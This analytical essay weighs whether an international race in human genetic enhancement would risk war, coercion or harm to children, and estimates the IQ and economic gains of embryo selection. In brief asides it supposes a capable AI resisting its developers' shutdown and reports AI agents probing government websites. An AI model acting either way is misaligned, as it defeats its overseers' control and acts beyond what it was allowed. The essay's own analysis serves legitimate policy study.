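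But some biological mistakes take decades to appear. A variant that improves school results at ten might cause an illness at forty. By the time doctors noticed, children born over forty years could be carrying it, and the country could not withdraw them the way an AI company can often withdraw a faulty model. A slow race leaves time for careful trials, but a complete trial of a germline method would last a lifetime, and even a patient government might not wait that long.

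### What rivals could do with twenty years

Negotiators could use a long delay to arrange compensation. Fearon points out that a rising state may have reason to give away some sources of its strength, because this makes its rivals less likely to attack. European powers sometimes did this by letting others match their territorial gains. The leader in an enhancement race could hand over its polygenic scores and laboratory methods. Its rival would still have to wait for enhanced children to grow up, but the gap between the two would be less likely to keep growing.

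A rival would have the same twenty years for sabotage. Its agents could corrupt genetic databases, recruit the best embryologists or spread rumours that selected children fall ill. They would do the most damage early, while the expertise was in a few laboratories and before many children had been born. Once the children were living in thousands of ordinary families, damage to a laboratory would affect only children not yet born.

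On the other hand, a government would gain less from each act of sabotage than in an AI race, though it would have many more opportunities to attempt one. Delaying an enhancement programme by two years would remove about two years' births from a change that takes decades, whereas an AI programme delayed that long might lose the lead.

Announcing a programme could also start a crisis before any enhanced children had grown up, because the declining state in Fearon's model acts on the shift in power that it expects. The political scientist Jack Levy notes that even a shift too small to put the rising state ahead can provoke military action, such as a limited preventive strike.

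Uncertainty should usually favour waiting. When a programme begins, nobody knows how many parents will take part or how well the scores will work, and a state loses very little military strength by waiting for better evidence. This is a good reason not to start a full-scale war but a weaker reason not to attack a laboratory, because a government that waits ten years for school results will have missed the best time to attack it.

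History does not show that slow shifts in power are safe. Fearon describes how German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once it was stronger it would have had reason to press its advantage, and Austria could not have stopped it. Fearon claims only that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself. He also cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. A recent case study, *Putin's Preventive War*, considers the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a preventive war too, but allows that nationalist or imperialist ideology may explain it better.

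These cases are only partly comparable. Russia's main arms programme was due for completion in 1917, so German leaders were looking a few years ahead, whereas an enhancement programme would give rivals decades. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) says that large and rapid shifts in economic power are exceedingly rare, which suggests that an economic rise seldom meets the model's condition for war. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* notes that power shifts have only sometimes led to war. It says that no democracy has ever started a preventive war, though many people would count the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 as one. Democracies have instead made concessions, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength. In an enhancement race, building up their own strength could mean starting their own programmes, which would avoid a war but continue the race.

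A long rivalry can become expensive enough to make war tempting. Powell shows this with a model in which states must keep paying for the forces that deter an attack. If the states are very patient, at least one prefers to fight when the share of their combined resources spent on arms exceeds the share that a war would destroy. For example, arms might take 12% every year, while a war would permanently destroy 10%. Powell cites President Eisenhower, who wrote in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war.

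Eisenhower did not start a war with the Soviet Union, and the Cold War continued for decades at great expense without direct war between the superpowers. Enhancement should also be less of a burden than missiles, because more capable workers are useful in peacetime. The danger is that a frightened rival would respond by buying weapons, which it would have to keep paying for until its own enhanced children grew up.

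Bargaining year by year also creates many chances for a mistake. The worked example assumes that both states know exactly how power will shift, but often they do not, and this is Fearon's other cause of war. In 1903 Russia refused to compromise with Japan over Korea and Manchuria, partly because its leaders underestimated the Japanese army. Japan could not correct them by saying how good its forces were, because they would not have believed it, and revealing its plans would have made the plans less likely to work. A government would find it even harder to prove what its twelve-year-olds will be able to do as adults. It might exaggerate their promise to win concessions, or understate it to avoid an attack.

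Even a small yearly risk would add up. If an AI race lasted five years with a 3% chance of war each year, the total chance of war would be about 14%. If an enhancement race lasted 30 years with a 1% chance each year, the total would be about 26%. To be as safe as the AI race, the enhancement race would need a yearly risk of about 0.5%, one sixth of the AI race's. Gradual change and the lack of a first-strike advantage make a reduction of that size plausible, but the theory of preventive war does not guarantee it.

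## The view that an enhancement race would still be dangerous

Shifts in power create a danger of preventive war, and a slower shift reduces it. Writers who warn about enhancement mostly describe other dangers. Countries might fight over whether anyone should enhance children. Governments might force their citizens to take part, and a rushed programme might injure the children. Enhanced people might also speed up the AI race. A slower pace offers less protection against these dangers, and all of them could arise without a race between states.

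### Fighting over the practice itself

Jamie Metzl, a former US National Security Council staffer who later sat on the World Health Organization's advisory committee on human genome editing, has described how enhancement could lead to war. In *The designer baby debate could start a war*, an excerpt from his book *Hacking Darwin* (2019), he asks the reader to imagine leading a country that has banned embryo selection and genetic alteration while other countries go ahead.

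The leader has three options. The first is to keep the ban and accept a gradual loss of competitiveness, in the hope that enhancement will prove harmful or disappointing. The second is to give in, as Bostrom expected holdouts to do. Talented people are leaving to get treatment abroad, parents hear about foreign children who do better on IQ tests, and the army worries about facing enhanced soldiers, so the leader calls a referendum and votes to join in. The third is to stop all other countries from enhancing their people.

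Metzl then considers how to do this. Persuasion is unlikely to work on countries enthusiastic about the technology. A treaty would be better, but governments have not managed an enforceable one on climate change, though most leaders agree on the danger. So the leader decides to make an example of a Central Asian country whose clinics take frozen eggs, sperm and skin samples from foreign parents. The country refuses a polite request to stop. Sanctions come next, and if they fail, military force is "certainly one option on the list".

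The motive is only partly fear of decline. The leader's citizens also believe that altering the human genome is wrong, and they expect the altered genes to reach their own descendants, much as genes from modified crops spread into neighbouring fields. Metzl combined the same motives in an earlier essay, *Brave New World War*, where he found it easy to believe that states would use military force to prevent both permanent changes to the human genetic code and an intolerable shift in the balance of power.

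A moral objection is harder to bargain over than a loss of power. A rising state can offer territory or influence to a rival that fears decline, but this would not satisfy people who think enhancement itself is wrong. They would also have no reason to wait twenty years for results, since the first births might be enough to provoke them. A method that failed to raise intelligence could offend them as much as one that worked.

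There is much less reason to fear the spread of genes from embryo selection than from editing. Apart from the few new mutations that everyone has, a selected child carries only its parents' gene variants, so its descendants would bring nothing unusual into another country's population. But editing could add genes that no human has carried before.

To support the idea that states might use force, Metzl cites an estimate that about 170 countries were invaded during the twentieth century, many for lesser reasons. This shows that invasions are common, but not that governments start them over medical practices. His comparison with modified crops suggests otherwise, since sharp disagreement between Europeans and Americans over those crops led to a trade dispute. A small country with notorious clinics might have reason to fear a raid. But Metzl only asks whether China and the United States would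 fight over enhancement, without predicting that they would, and sanctions seem far more likely than war.

This danger could arise without a race, because it takes only one country that permits enhancement and one determined opponent that isn't pursuing it. In a race, opponents would fear for their national security as well as object on moral grounds, which could make force more tempting. But if all the great powers had joined the race, few countries strong enough to enforce a ban would still want one.

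Metzl's remedy is a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Advanced countries would share their basic science with the others, and all members would accept common rules, with sanctions for governments that allowed systematic violations. He proposes a rule that germline changes should not be inheritable. This rule would not obviously cover embryo selection, the only method now on sale, because selection changes no DNA. The treaty would therefore need a separate rule for it.

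People within one country could also fight over enhancement. *Thoughts on minimizing designer baby drama*, an online essay, predicts a huge internet quarrel that might lead to violence. It suggests making selection and editing cheaper while slowing research into which genes affect intelligence.

### Coercion at home

A ban would itself require coercion. Enhancement is hard to detect, so Metzl imagines border officials giving pregnancy tests to women arriving from abroad and questioning the pregnant ones with a polygraph. If the officials found enhanced people, the state would have to exile them, imprison them or forbid them to have children. He thinks enforcing the ban would take the powers of a police state, and his imaginary leader is alarmed to notice that defending the nation's genetic purity sounds like Nazism.

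Bostrom thought some governments that favoured enhancement might offer people incentives to use genetic selection. Their aim might be to increase the country's stock of talent, or to make society more stable by selecting for traits such as docility, obedience and conformity in everyone outside the ruling clan. He also thought a state might pay surrogate mothers to take part in a large eugenics programme.

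Bostrom wrote about inducements and did not predict force. But a government in a race could go from paying people to pressuring them if volunteers came forward too slowly. It would be most tempted to do so with iterated embryo selection, which could bring the largest gains but may require people to raise children who are not genetically theirs.

Selecting for obedience has less to do with foreign rivals. A ruler who feared only his own people might want it, and in a race it would have a cost. By Bostrom's estimate, choosing the best of ten embryos for intelligence could add at most about 11.5 IQ points. If a clinic instead ranks the embryos on an equal mix of two unrelated traits, the gain in each trait falls to

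1/√2 ≈ 71%

of what it would have been if the clinic had selected for that trait alone. The gain in intelligence would then be about 8 points. A government that needed inventive scientists might also hesitate to select for conformity. Iterated selection would ease this trade-off, as Bostrom points out, because it offers enough selection to change several traits at once.

Obedience would also be hard to predict. Researchers would need to measure it reliably in hundreds of thousands of people, and people answering an authoritarian government's questionnaire have good reason to sound loyal even if they are not.

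In an online exchange with Benson-Tilsen, one critic predicted an international arms race to produce embryos as intelligent and politically loyal as possible. The critic reasoned that a very small advantage in intelligence brings a very large advantage in almost every kind of power. Foreign companies might copy an American company's method within six months, which would push the American company to release its next one sooner.

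Benson-Tilsen answered that people's extreme fear of eugenics is partly good, because it creates the political will to stop states from controlling reproduction. He wants parents to make the decisions, and he would like the United States to lead in developing the technology, with strong legal barriers against government interference. But he also wishes someone would study what states have done with similar motives, because he finds that conversations about the subject quickly get stuck.

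*The principle of genomic liberty* spells out what leaving the decision to parents would mean. Parents would have a very strong right not to intervene in their child's genes. Their freedom to intervene would have limits, and the principle would not protect, for example, choices that remove a core aspect of human nature or impose extreme burdens on other citizens. It would stop a government from ordering people to select embryos, but would not clearly stop a government from paying them to, which is what Bostrom described.

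The critic replied that laws carry less weight during a cold war than in peacetime, since incentives shape culture and culture shapes laws. This reply is strong because legal protection would be under most strain when the government had the most to gain from removing it. Hostility to eugenics can last a long time, and Bostrom mentions that post-war Germany has kept well away from any reproductive practice that might look like enhancement. But Germany has never done this while a rival was raising an enhanced generation, so its example does not answer the critic.

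Governments have interfered with reproduction for purely domestic reasons, so coercion can happen without a race. A race would add urgency and give governments an excuse to treat parents who refuse enhancement as disloyal.

### Haste with children

The physical risk depends on the method. Ordinary embryo selection adds little to the risks of IVF, because the doctor might have implanted the same embryo by chance. Bostrom thought the simplest forms of selection could largely do without the safety studies that new treatments usually need, which take at least ten years between the first laboratory success and use in patients. But he warned that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could have *epigenetic* abnormalities, which are errors in the chemical marks that control which genes are active.

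Editing carries the most obvious risks. In a set of slides, Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society, an American organisation critical of germline editing, lists mutations in the wrong part of the genome, inaccurate edits, and *mosaicism*, in which only some of a child's cells carry the edit. The molecules that cut the DNA may also remain active for too long. She stresses that the changes are irreversible and that the children's descendants would inherit them.

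Unless a harmful edit prevents people from having children, the number of carriers would stay about the same from one generation to the next, even though not every descendant would inherit it. Suppose that 1,000 people each carry the edit on a single copy of a gene and have two children each. Each child has a 50% chance of inheriting it, so about 1,000 of the 2,000 children will carry it, as will about 1,000 of the grandchildren.

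Once doctors had traced the problem to the edit, however, carriers could use IVF and implant only embryos without it. This could stop the mistake from passing to the next generation, but it would not help people already living with it.

Iterated selection creates a risk of its own, because a government could create, for example, 100,000 children from the same few cell lines. If one of those lines had a hidden fault, half or even all of the children who came from it might inherit the fault.

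A company can often withdraw a faulty AI model at once, whereas a government cannot withdraw people whose enhancement went wrong and would owe them care for the rest of their lives. But switching off a model doesn't undo the damage it has already caused, and a company cannot recall model weights that others have downloaded. A sufficiently capable AI might also prevent its developers from shutting it down. A bad enhancement programme harms more people only as fast as children are born and creates no new cases once the clinics close, so its mistakes are much less likely to get out of control, though they are harder to reverse than most AI mistakes.

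Scientists have already acted hastily without a race between states. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, whose embryos he had altered to try to make them immune to HIV. The Hastings Center's *Transcending Borders in the Ethical Oversight of Human Genome Editing* also mentions a Russian scientist who said he had edited human eggs to repair a gene linked to deafness, and private companies working on genetic tests for profit. Darnovsky asks whether competing fertility clinics would offer parents the latest upgrades, and names national rivalry as another force that might push the technology forward.

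A race would mainly increase the number of people put at risk. He Jiankui endangered a few children, but a government could endanger thousands before anyone knew the results. In *Brave New World War*, Metzl asks whether countries would really wait 30 years to see the consequences of a rival's programme before starting their own.

The rival's programme might not exist. Bostrom points out that a project can behave as if it were in a race merely because it fears being overtaken. The Allies rushed to build the atomic bomb partly because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close to having one. Enhancement seems especially prone to this mistake, because a failing programme can look much like a successful one until the children are old enough to test.

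### Feeding the AI race

Enhanced people would choose careers like anyone else, and many clever people already choose to work on AI. In *SRG 4*, the reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant hoped that enhancement would produce people able to solve problems that threaten humanity. Another replied that smarter people can also come up with more dangerous ideas.

Benson-Tilsen tested his own support for enhancement by listing every reason he could think of why the second participant might be right. He says that he does not believe many of these arguments, but that some give him real pause. As in his other work, he assumes that AGI would probably kill everyone unless researchers first learned to make it safe.

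He mainly argues that more intelligence speeds up some kinds of work more than others. It helps most where progress depends on difficult new ideas, as in basic AI research. Regulating AI depends more on convincing the public and politicians, so it might not speed up as much. If AI research got far enough ahead of regulation, developers might be able to evade the rules altogether, as some people evade taxes. Large AI projects depend less on new ideas, but their money and prestige would attract enhanced people. Years of warnings about the dangers have not stopped people from joining these projects.

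Enhancing human intelligence might also help safety research less than it helps research into more powerful AI. Benson-Tilsen suggests that safety research is harder to divide among many people and that one good idea less often leads to the next. It would therefore gain most from a few extremely intelligent people, while AI development would also benefit from a larger number of moderately intelligent ones. If he is right, ordinary embryo selection, which would come first, would favour AI development because it would produce many slightly more intelligent people. The exceptional people whom safety research needs would come later, through something like iterated selection.

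Speeding up AI development and safety research equally would not be enough if safety research were behind. Suppose that when the first enhanced researchers start work, AGI is 10 years away and a method of making it safe is 20 years away. If enhancement makes all research 50% faster, AGI arrives after 6.7 years and the safety method after 13.3. AGI still comes first, and it arrives 3.3 years sooner than it would have without enhancement. With AI development 50% faster, safety research would have to run at more than three times its old pace for the safety method to arrive first. If safety research were ahead to begin with, an equal speed-up would do no harm.

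Benson-Tilsen also worries that enhancement would make people more capable without making them wiser. He compares this to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult but not the self-control. A commenter added that millions of people must have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them work on the dangers of AI. The commenter took this as a sign that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with good strategic judgement. Benson-Tilsen replied that such judgement probably needs both high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified, so raising intelligence would still help the people who have those traits.

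He makes the opposite case in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, partly through what philosophers call a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence happened to be the safest, so raising it would probably help. But his own list of doubts includes a reason, other than coincidence, that the present level has an advantage. Today's laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, and a rapid change could disrupt them.

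He also argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. For example, piling up nuclear material until it melts down is easier than building a reactor that produces electricity safely. Those extra ideas are especially important if humanity has only one chance to build AGI safely, because researchers could not learn from a fatal mistake and would have to rely on theory. More intelligent AI researchers might also understand the danger sooner and stop. Their colleagues could not easily dismiss warnings from people who were obviously cleverer and knew just as much about AI.

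Both sides of this argument depend on guesses about how enhanced people would behave, and there is little evidence to choose between them. But Benson-Tilsen's hopeful case assumes that enhancement is widely available, so that the responsible majority becomes better at restraining a reckless minority. A race between states would make that less likely. Governments might reserve the best techniques for chosen families and steer the children towards military research. An enhanced scientist who thought an AI project was too dangerous might have no power to stop it, particularly in a country that had selected for obedience.

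Private clinics could enhance future AI researchers even without a race, so a race would worsen this danger but is not its only cause. The danger also depends on AI arriving late. If AI arrives in 2032, as Metaculus forecasts, enhanced people will be too young to affect the outcome. They would matter most during a long international halt to AI development, which a single theoretical breakthrough by a small group might end.

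### Drexel's claim that genetics is the more worrying race

In *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* (The New Atlantis, autumn 2025), Bill Drexel thinks Americans are worrying about the wrong arms race with China. He calls fears of uncontrollable machine minds abstract, and argues that widespread genetic engineering is a more concrete and more certain danger.

In Drexel's account, AI makes the genetic race possible. Programs that learn the patterns of human language can learn the patterns of DNA in much the same way. Evo 2, for example, learned from almost nine trillion *nucleotides*, the chemical letters of DNA, from species across all domains of life. Drexel expects tools like this to make predictions about embryos far more accurate. If clinics could also make eggs from ordinary body cells, parents could choose from a vast number of embryos. He therefore expects embryo selection to produce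 designer babies before gene editing does.

He thinks China is well placed to lead. It aims to overtake the United States in AI by 2030 and in biotechnology by 2035, and it has a clear advantage in genetic data. American limits on chip exports are meant to hold back the largest AI systems, but he says they do little to slow AI for genetics.

Drexel also argues that China is more willing to take risks. In 2019 a Chinese laboratory reported putting a human gene involved in brain development into macaque monkeys. Six of the eleven died or were aborted, and the researchers said the others performed better on cognitive tests. BGI, a large Chinese genetics company with heavy state support, has studied the genetic basis of IQ. A Reuters investigation found that BGI developed its widely used prenatal test with the Chinese army. Its president reportedly forbids employees to have children with birth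 defects, a form of coercion unrelated to any enhancement race. The Chinese government's 2021 five-year plan includes the goal of improving "the quality of the birth population".

This is better evidence that some Chinese institutions would accept risks than that the government plans to raise the nation's intelligence. Improving the quality of births could simply mean preventing inherited diseases, and a study of IQ genes falls far short of a national programme. The official newspaper People's Daily at first praised He Jiankui's experiment, but the government later imprisoned him. Drexel mentions this himself and attributes the prison sentence to the international backlash.

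The United States is involved too. In *The Ethics and Security Challenge of Gene Editing* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, 2023), the political scientist Yelena Biberman discusses gene editing as a *security dilemma*, in which one state arms itself out of fear and so frightens others into doing the same. She is mostly concerned with genetic weapons, but she also quotes a biographer of Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of modern gene editing, who wrote that the Pentagon's research agency had a project with Doudna's laboratory to study how to create genetically enhanced soldiers. A Chinese official could cite that project as evidence in an essay much like Drexel's.

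Warnings like these could help start the race they describe if governments took them as a reason to begin their own programmes. Drexel suggests an early international declaration of principles, like the one the State Department launched on the military use of AI, and does not call for an American enhancement programme. But he says the United States would first have to decide what its principles are.

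His comparison with AI is the weakest part of his argument. Fears of losing control of AI were less abstract a year later, when OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed government websites. Widespread genetic selection could be more certain than losing control of AI without being more dangerous. Much of what he fears, such as forced selection or reckless experiments, could happen without a foreign rival and would harm a country's own people first. The threat to other countries would come later, because children selected with the help of AI would take as long to grow up as any others.

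## How much an enhanced generation would add to national power

An enhancement programme might raise the average IQ of a country's workers by a quarter of a point, or it might produce tens of thousands of exceptional scientists. The size of the gain depends on the method and on the accuracy of the polygenic score, and all three views depend on the size of the gain. If it is small, the race hardly matters even without advanced AI, and a rival has little reason to attack.

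### The gain from choosing the best embryo

The expected gain in IQ points from implanting the best-scoring of n embryos, compared with one picked at random, is

gain = kₙ × √(r²/2) × 15

Here kₙ is the average number of standard deviations by which the best of n random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, and r² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts among unrelated people. The formula halves this share because a couple can choose only among their own embryos, and only about half of the genetic variation in a population lies between children of the same parents.

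With ten embryos, k is 1.54. If the score predicts 33% of the variation, the gain is

1.54 × √0.165 × 15 ≈ 9 points

Choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 5 IQ points if the genetic score predicted 10% of the variation in intelligence. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* took 33% as a rough limit for scores that use common genetic variants and ordinary research tests, and at that limit the gain would be 9 points. Bostrom's higher figure of 11.5 points corresponds to a score that predicts half of the variation.

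Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, checked this kind of formula on simulated embryos. They randomly paired young Greek men who had taken cognitive tests as hypothetical parents, then simulated offspring from each pair's DNA. The score they used predicted 4.3% of the variation in the men's test results. Choosing the best of ten simulated embryos gained about 3 points and the best of five about 2.5, close to what the formula gives.

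A couple could not count on the average gain. In one of the researchers' examples, average parents choose among ten embryos using a score that predicts 15% of the variation in IQ. Their child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95% range runs from 88 to 125, and the child has about a one in four chance of being below average. When the researchers looked at real families with about ten grown children each, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

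This uncertainty matters much less to a government. Among 10,000 selected children, good and bad luck would nearly cancel out, changing the group's average by only about 0.15 points. But if the score is misleading, every child's expected gain is smaller than predicted, and enlarging the programme would not correct that.

### How much accuracy survives between siblings

Polygenic scores for intelligence mislead in this way when researchers measure their accuracy among unrelated people instead of siblings. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* defends using population figures for most purposes but concedes that embryo selection depends on prediction within a family.

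*Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence cognitive abilities* (Lin et al., 2025) compares how well polygenic scores predict intelligence among unrelated people and between non-identical twins, using twins from England and Wales tested at ages from seven to 25. Among unrelated young adults, a score one standard deviation higher went with intelligence about 0.30 standard deviations higher. Between twins, the figure was 0.15. The score also lost about half of its accuracy between twins at younger ages. For adult height, the figure fell only from 0.61 to 0.53, so the large loss has something to do with intelligence and schooling in particular.

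If b is the figure between siblings, the formula becomes

gain = kₙ × b × √½ × 15

With b at 0.15, choosing the best of ten embryos adds about 2.4 points, and choosing the best of five adds about 1.9. A government using the population figure would have expected 4.9 points from ten. The 2.4-point estimate is rough, because the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to nearly 4 points within the margin of error on b.

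Newer scores predict intelligence better among unrelated people. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, combined genetic data on intelligence and education into a score that predicted 12% of the variation in intelligence by early adulthood. They tested it on white British children, and scores built on data from Europeans usually work less well for people of other ancestries. If this score also lost half its accuracy between siblings, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 2.8 IQ points on average.

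All these figures are arguably too low. Research tests are often short, and a person's result depends partly on luck on the day, which hides some of the change in underlying ability that selection would produce. If a test has a reliability of 0.6, meaning that 60% of the variation in its results reflects real differences, we can correct for this by dividing b by √0.6. That would raise b from 0.15 to 0.19 and the gain from ten embryos to about 3.2 points.

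Larger studies will improve the scores, but only up to a limit. The blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* bases its limit on a large study of siblings, which found that common variants could explain at most 14% of the variation in IQ within families. Choosing among ten embryos with a score that captured all of that variation would gain about 6 points, compared with 9 points if the limit is based on data from unrelated people. For comparison, the post reports that one person's results on two tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. Both limits leave out better tests and rare variants, which could raise them.

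Companies claim larger gains. A promised gap of 14 points between the top and bottom of ten embryos amounts to a gain of 7 points over a random choice, because on a bell curve the best embryo is on average as far above the mean as the worst is below it. That would require b to be about 0.43, nearly three times the figure that Lin and colleagues found. Commercial developers may have better scores, since they can combine more data and correct for unreliable tests. But they often keep their methods secret, so other researchers cannot rebuild a score and test it on their own samples of siblings. Until they can, a government should treat such a promise as unproven and plan on the independent estimate of 2 or 3 points.

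All of these figures assume that the best embryo becomes a child. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled the losses from abnormal embryos, failed implantation and miscarriage in two groups of real IVF patients. With the best score available in 2016, a theoretical gain of about 3 points from ten embryos fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. People who seek IVF often have fertility problems, so a state that recruited young volunteers would lose less of the gain.

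### From one child to a country

Suppose a government nonetheless achieves a gain of 5 points per child and persuades the parents of 10% of all babies to take part, which would be a very high uptake. The average IQ of each year's births would rise by 0.5 points. Once half the workforce had been born under the programme, the average worker's IQ would be 0.25 points higher.

The effect on exceptional ability is much larger in relative terms. About 0.135% of people have an IQ above 145, three standard deviations above the mean. Among the selected children the share is 0.383%, because the curve is so steep there that a small shift carries many people over the line. The share in the whole cohort is

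0.9 × 0.135% + 0.1 × 0.383% ≈ 0.160%

This is an increase of about 18%. The results for other gains, with the same uptake, are:

| Gain per selected child | Rise in cohort average | Rise in workforce average | Increase in share of cohort above 145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 points (twin study) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 5 points | 0.5 | 0.25 | 18% |
| 7 points (14-point gap) | 0.7 | 0.35 | 32% |
| 9 points (higher ceiling) | 0.9 | 0.45 | 51% |

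The average IQ matters more for the economy, since most of what a country produces comes from millions of people in ordinary jobs. The top end matters more for research, where a few people make a large share of the discoveries. In a country with four million births a year, somewhat more than the United States has, an 18% increase means about 6,400 people with an IQ above 145 in each cohort instead of 5,400. The government would have to arrange 400,000 IVF births to get the extra thousand, and many of them would work outside research, in fields such as surgery or banking.

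A government interested mainly in research could do better by choosing parents with high scores. Karavani and colleagues note that the expected gain does not depend on the parents' own total scores, and these parents' children would start closer to 145. If the children in the programme would have averaged 110 without selection, with a standard deviation of 14, a 5-point gain would add roughly 4,000 people above 145, compared with 1,000 in a programme open to everybody. Restricting the programme in this way would make it much less popular.

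Shulman and Bostrom expected no drastic effects within 50 years but thought that large ones could build up over several generations. In a table in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that if about one child in 400 were selected from two embryos, the direct effect would be negligible and the public controversy would matter more. If 10% of children were selected from ten embryos each, a large fraction of Harvard undergraduates would be enhanced, and the next generation of enhanced people would dominate intellectually demanding professions.

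The second prediction depends on his figure of 11.5 points per child. If selected people made up a tenth of their cohort, that gain would make them about half of everyone in it with an IQ above 145. A gain of 5 points would make them about a quarter, and the 2.4 points from the twin study would make them about 16%, a share too small for most people at Harvard to notice. Shulman and Bostrom's general judgement still looks right, but for ordinary selection the evidence now favours its more modest end.

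### What iterated selection would change

More embryos would not make up for a score that predicts intelligence poorly. If clinics could grow eggs from stem cells and give each couple 100 embryos, one round of selection would add about 15 IQ points with a score that predicts 33% of the variation, but about 4 points at the accuracy that Lin and colleagues measured between twins.

Repeated rounds of embryo selection could do much more. EA Forum's reference article *Iterated embryo selection* describes the theoretical gain as several standard deviations, and three standard deviations are 45 IQ points. If a state used the method for only 1% of births and gained 50 points per child, the cohort's average would rise by 0.5 points, the same as when 10% of children gain 5 points. But 63% of the enhanced children would have an IQ above 145, so the share of the cohort above that level would be nearly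 six times as high as without enhancement, compared with 18% higher when 10% of children gain 5 points.

In the country with four million births a year, this would add about 25,000 people above 145 every year from only 40,000 enhanced children. If people work for 40 years, the existing workforce would contain about 216,000 such people. Enhanced workers above 145 would outnumber them within nine years of the first enhanced cohort's starting work, so the pool from which the country draws its best researchers would double in a decade. The workforce as a whole would still be changing slowly, so a rival that tracked only the national average would miss the growth in this pool.

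A gain of 50 points is much less certain. Choosing the best of ten embryos each round, at 2.4 points per round, would take about 21 rounds to reach it, while Bostrom's 11.5 points per round would take four or five. In practice the gains would shrink. After several rounds, nearly all the embryos would carry the favoured version of many variants, leaving less to choose between. Many of the variants in a score are also only markers that lie near the DNA that makes the difference, and each round shuffles the DNA and separates some markers from their causes.

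*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* also warns that the effects of moving a trait many standard deviations are unclear. Researchers estimate the weight of each genetic variant from people with ordinary combinations of genes, and the sum of those weights may not predict intelligence for combinations no one has ever had. Carmi Lab points out that genetic tendencies towards higher IQ overlap with risks of anorexia and autism. An overlap that hardly matters after a gain of 3 IQ points could matter a great deal after a gain of 50. A state could also select against those risks, but the gain in intelligence would then be somewhat smaller.

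MIRI thought that iterated selection might be the only form of enhancement, apart from copying human brains into computers, powerful enough to substantially affect whether humanity gets safe AI first. Similarly, the case for treating enhancement as a serious source of national power depends almost entirely on iterated selection, or something equally strong, rather than on what clinics sell today.

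### Cognitive skill and economic growth

In *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?*, Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann (2012) compared economic growth in 50 countries from 1960 to 2000 with students' scores on international mathematics and science tests. Countries whose students scored one standard deviation higher grew about two percentage points a year faster, after allowing for how rich they were at the start. A country that grows at 3% a year instead of 1% is about 80% richer after 30 years.

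If 15 IQ points correspond to one standard deviation on those tests, a rise of 0.25 IQ points would add about 0.03 percentage points to annual growth. After 30 years the country would be about 1% richer than it would otherwise have been. The economists Garett Jones and Joel Schneider had earlier used national IQ figures to estimate a similar effect, about 0.11 percentage points of annual growth for each IQ point.

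Jones argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that a country gains far more from its average intelligence than individuals gain from their own. A worker with one more IQ point earns about 1% more on average, but differences between countries suggest an effect around six times as large. He gives several reasons: smarter groups save more and cooperate better, they may vote for better policies, and in delicate work one person's mistake can ruin what everyone else has done. On his figures, a quarter-point rise in average IQ would eventually raise output by about 1.5%, compared with 0.25% from the workers' own higher wages alone.

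Researchers disagree about why richer countries have higher test scores. Rich countries can afford good schools, healthy food and clean water, all of which raise scores, so wealth must explain some of the link. Good government could also raise both wealth and scores. The national IQ figures that Jones relied on also have a poor reputation, because some come from small or unrepresentative samples.

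Hanushek and Woessmann looked for evidence that skill leads to economic growth rather than the reverse. In one analysis, they compared the earnings of immigrants to the United States. Immigrants who had gone to school in countries with high test scores earned more than those who had gone to school in countries with low scores. Among immigrants from the same countries who had gone to American schools, the home country's scores made no such difference. This is good evidence that employers pay for the skills the tests measure, but it does not show that a whole country's growth rate depends on those skills.

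In *A New Global Policy Regime Founded on Invalid Statistics?*, Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye (2017) objected that the original comparison matched test scores with economic growth in the same decades, when many of the students tested had not yet started work. They compared scores with growth in later periods and found a much weaker relationship.

These findings are also hard to apply to embryos, because the immigrant evidence suggests that schools produced the valuable skills. Immigrants from the same countries fared differently after different schooling. Genetic selection might help children learn more from the same lessons, but a country with poor schools would waste some of that ability. The estimates of about 1% or 1.5% are therefore better read as generous guesses than as forecasts.

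Even the generous figure is small compared with ordinary shifts in national power. Suppose two countries have equal output, and each one's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined output. If one becomes 1.5% richer over decades, its chance rises from 50% to about 50.4%. In the worked example of preventive war, fighting became worthwhile only when a country's chance of winning shifted by about three percentage points in a single year. Ordinary embryo selection would fall far short of that, so a government that attacked over it would have badly misjudged the effect or would be acting for other reasons. Iterated selection could still come close, because it would mainly affect research and these estimates are about averages.

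### Why rivals would share the gains

Research gives a country a limited advantage over others because discoveries spread. In *International Technology Diffusion*, Wolfgang Keller (2004) concluded that technology from abroad accounts for 90% or more of productivity growth in most countries. If enhanced scientists in one country found a cheaper way to make batteries, factories elsewhere would soon use it. The scientists' own country would gain from patents and from being first, but those gains are only part of the discovery's value.

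This weakens the reason to race. A government that cared only about its people's living standards might prefer to let a neighbour pay for the programme and then import the results. It would worry more about discoveries that the neighbour could keep secret, which are mostly military. The leads these discoveries give can be valuable but are often short. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

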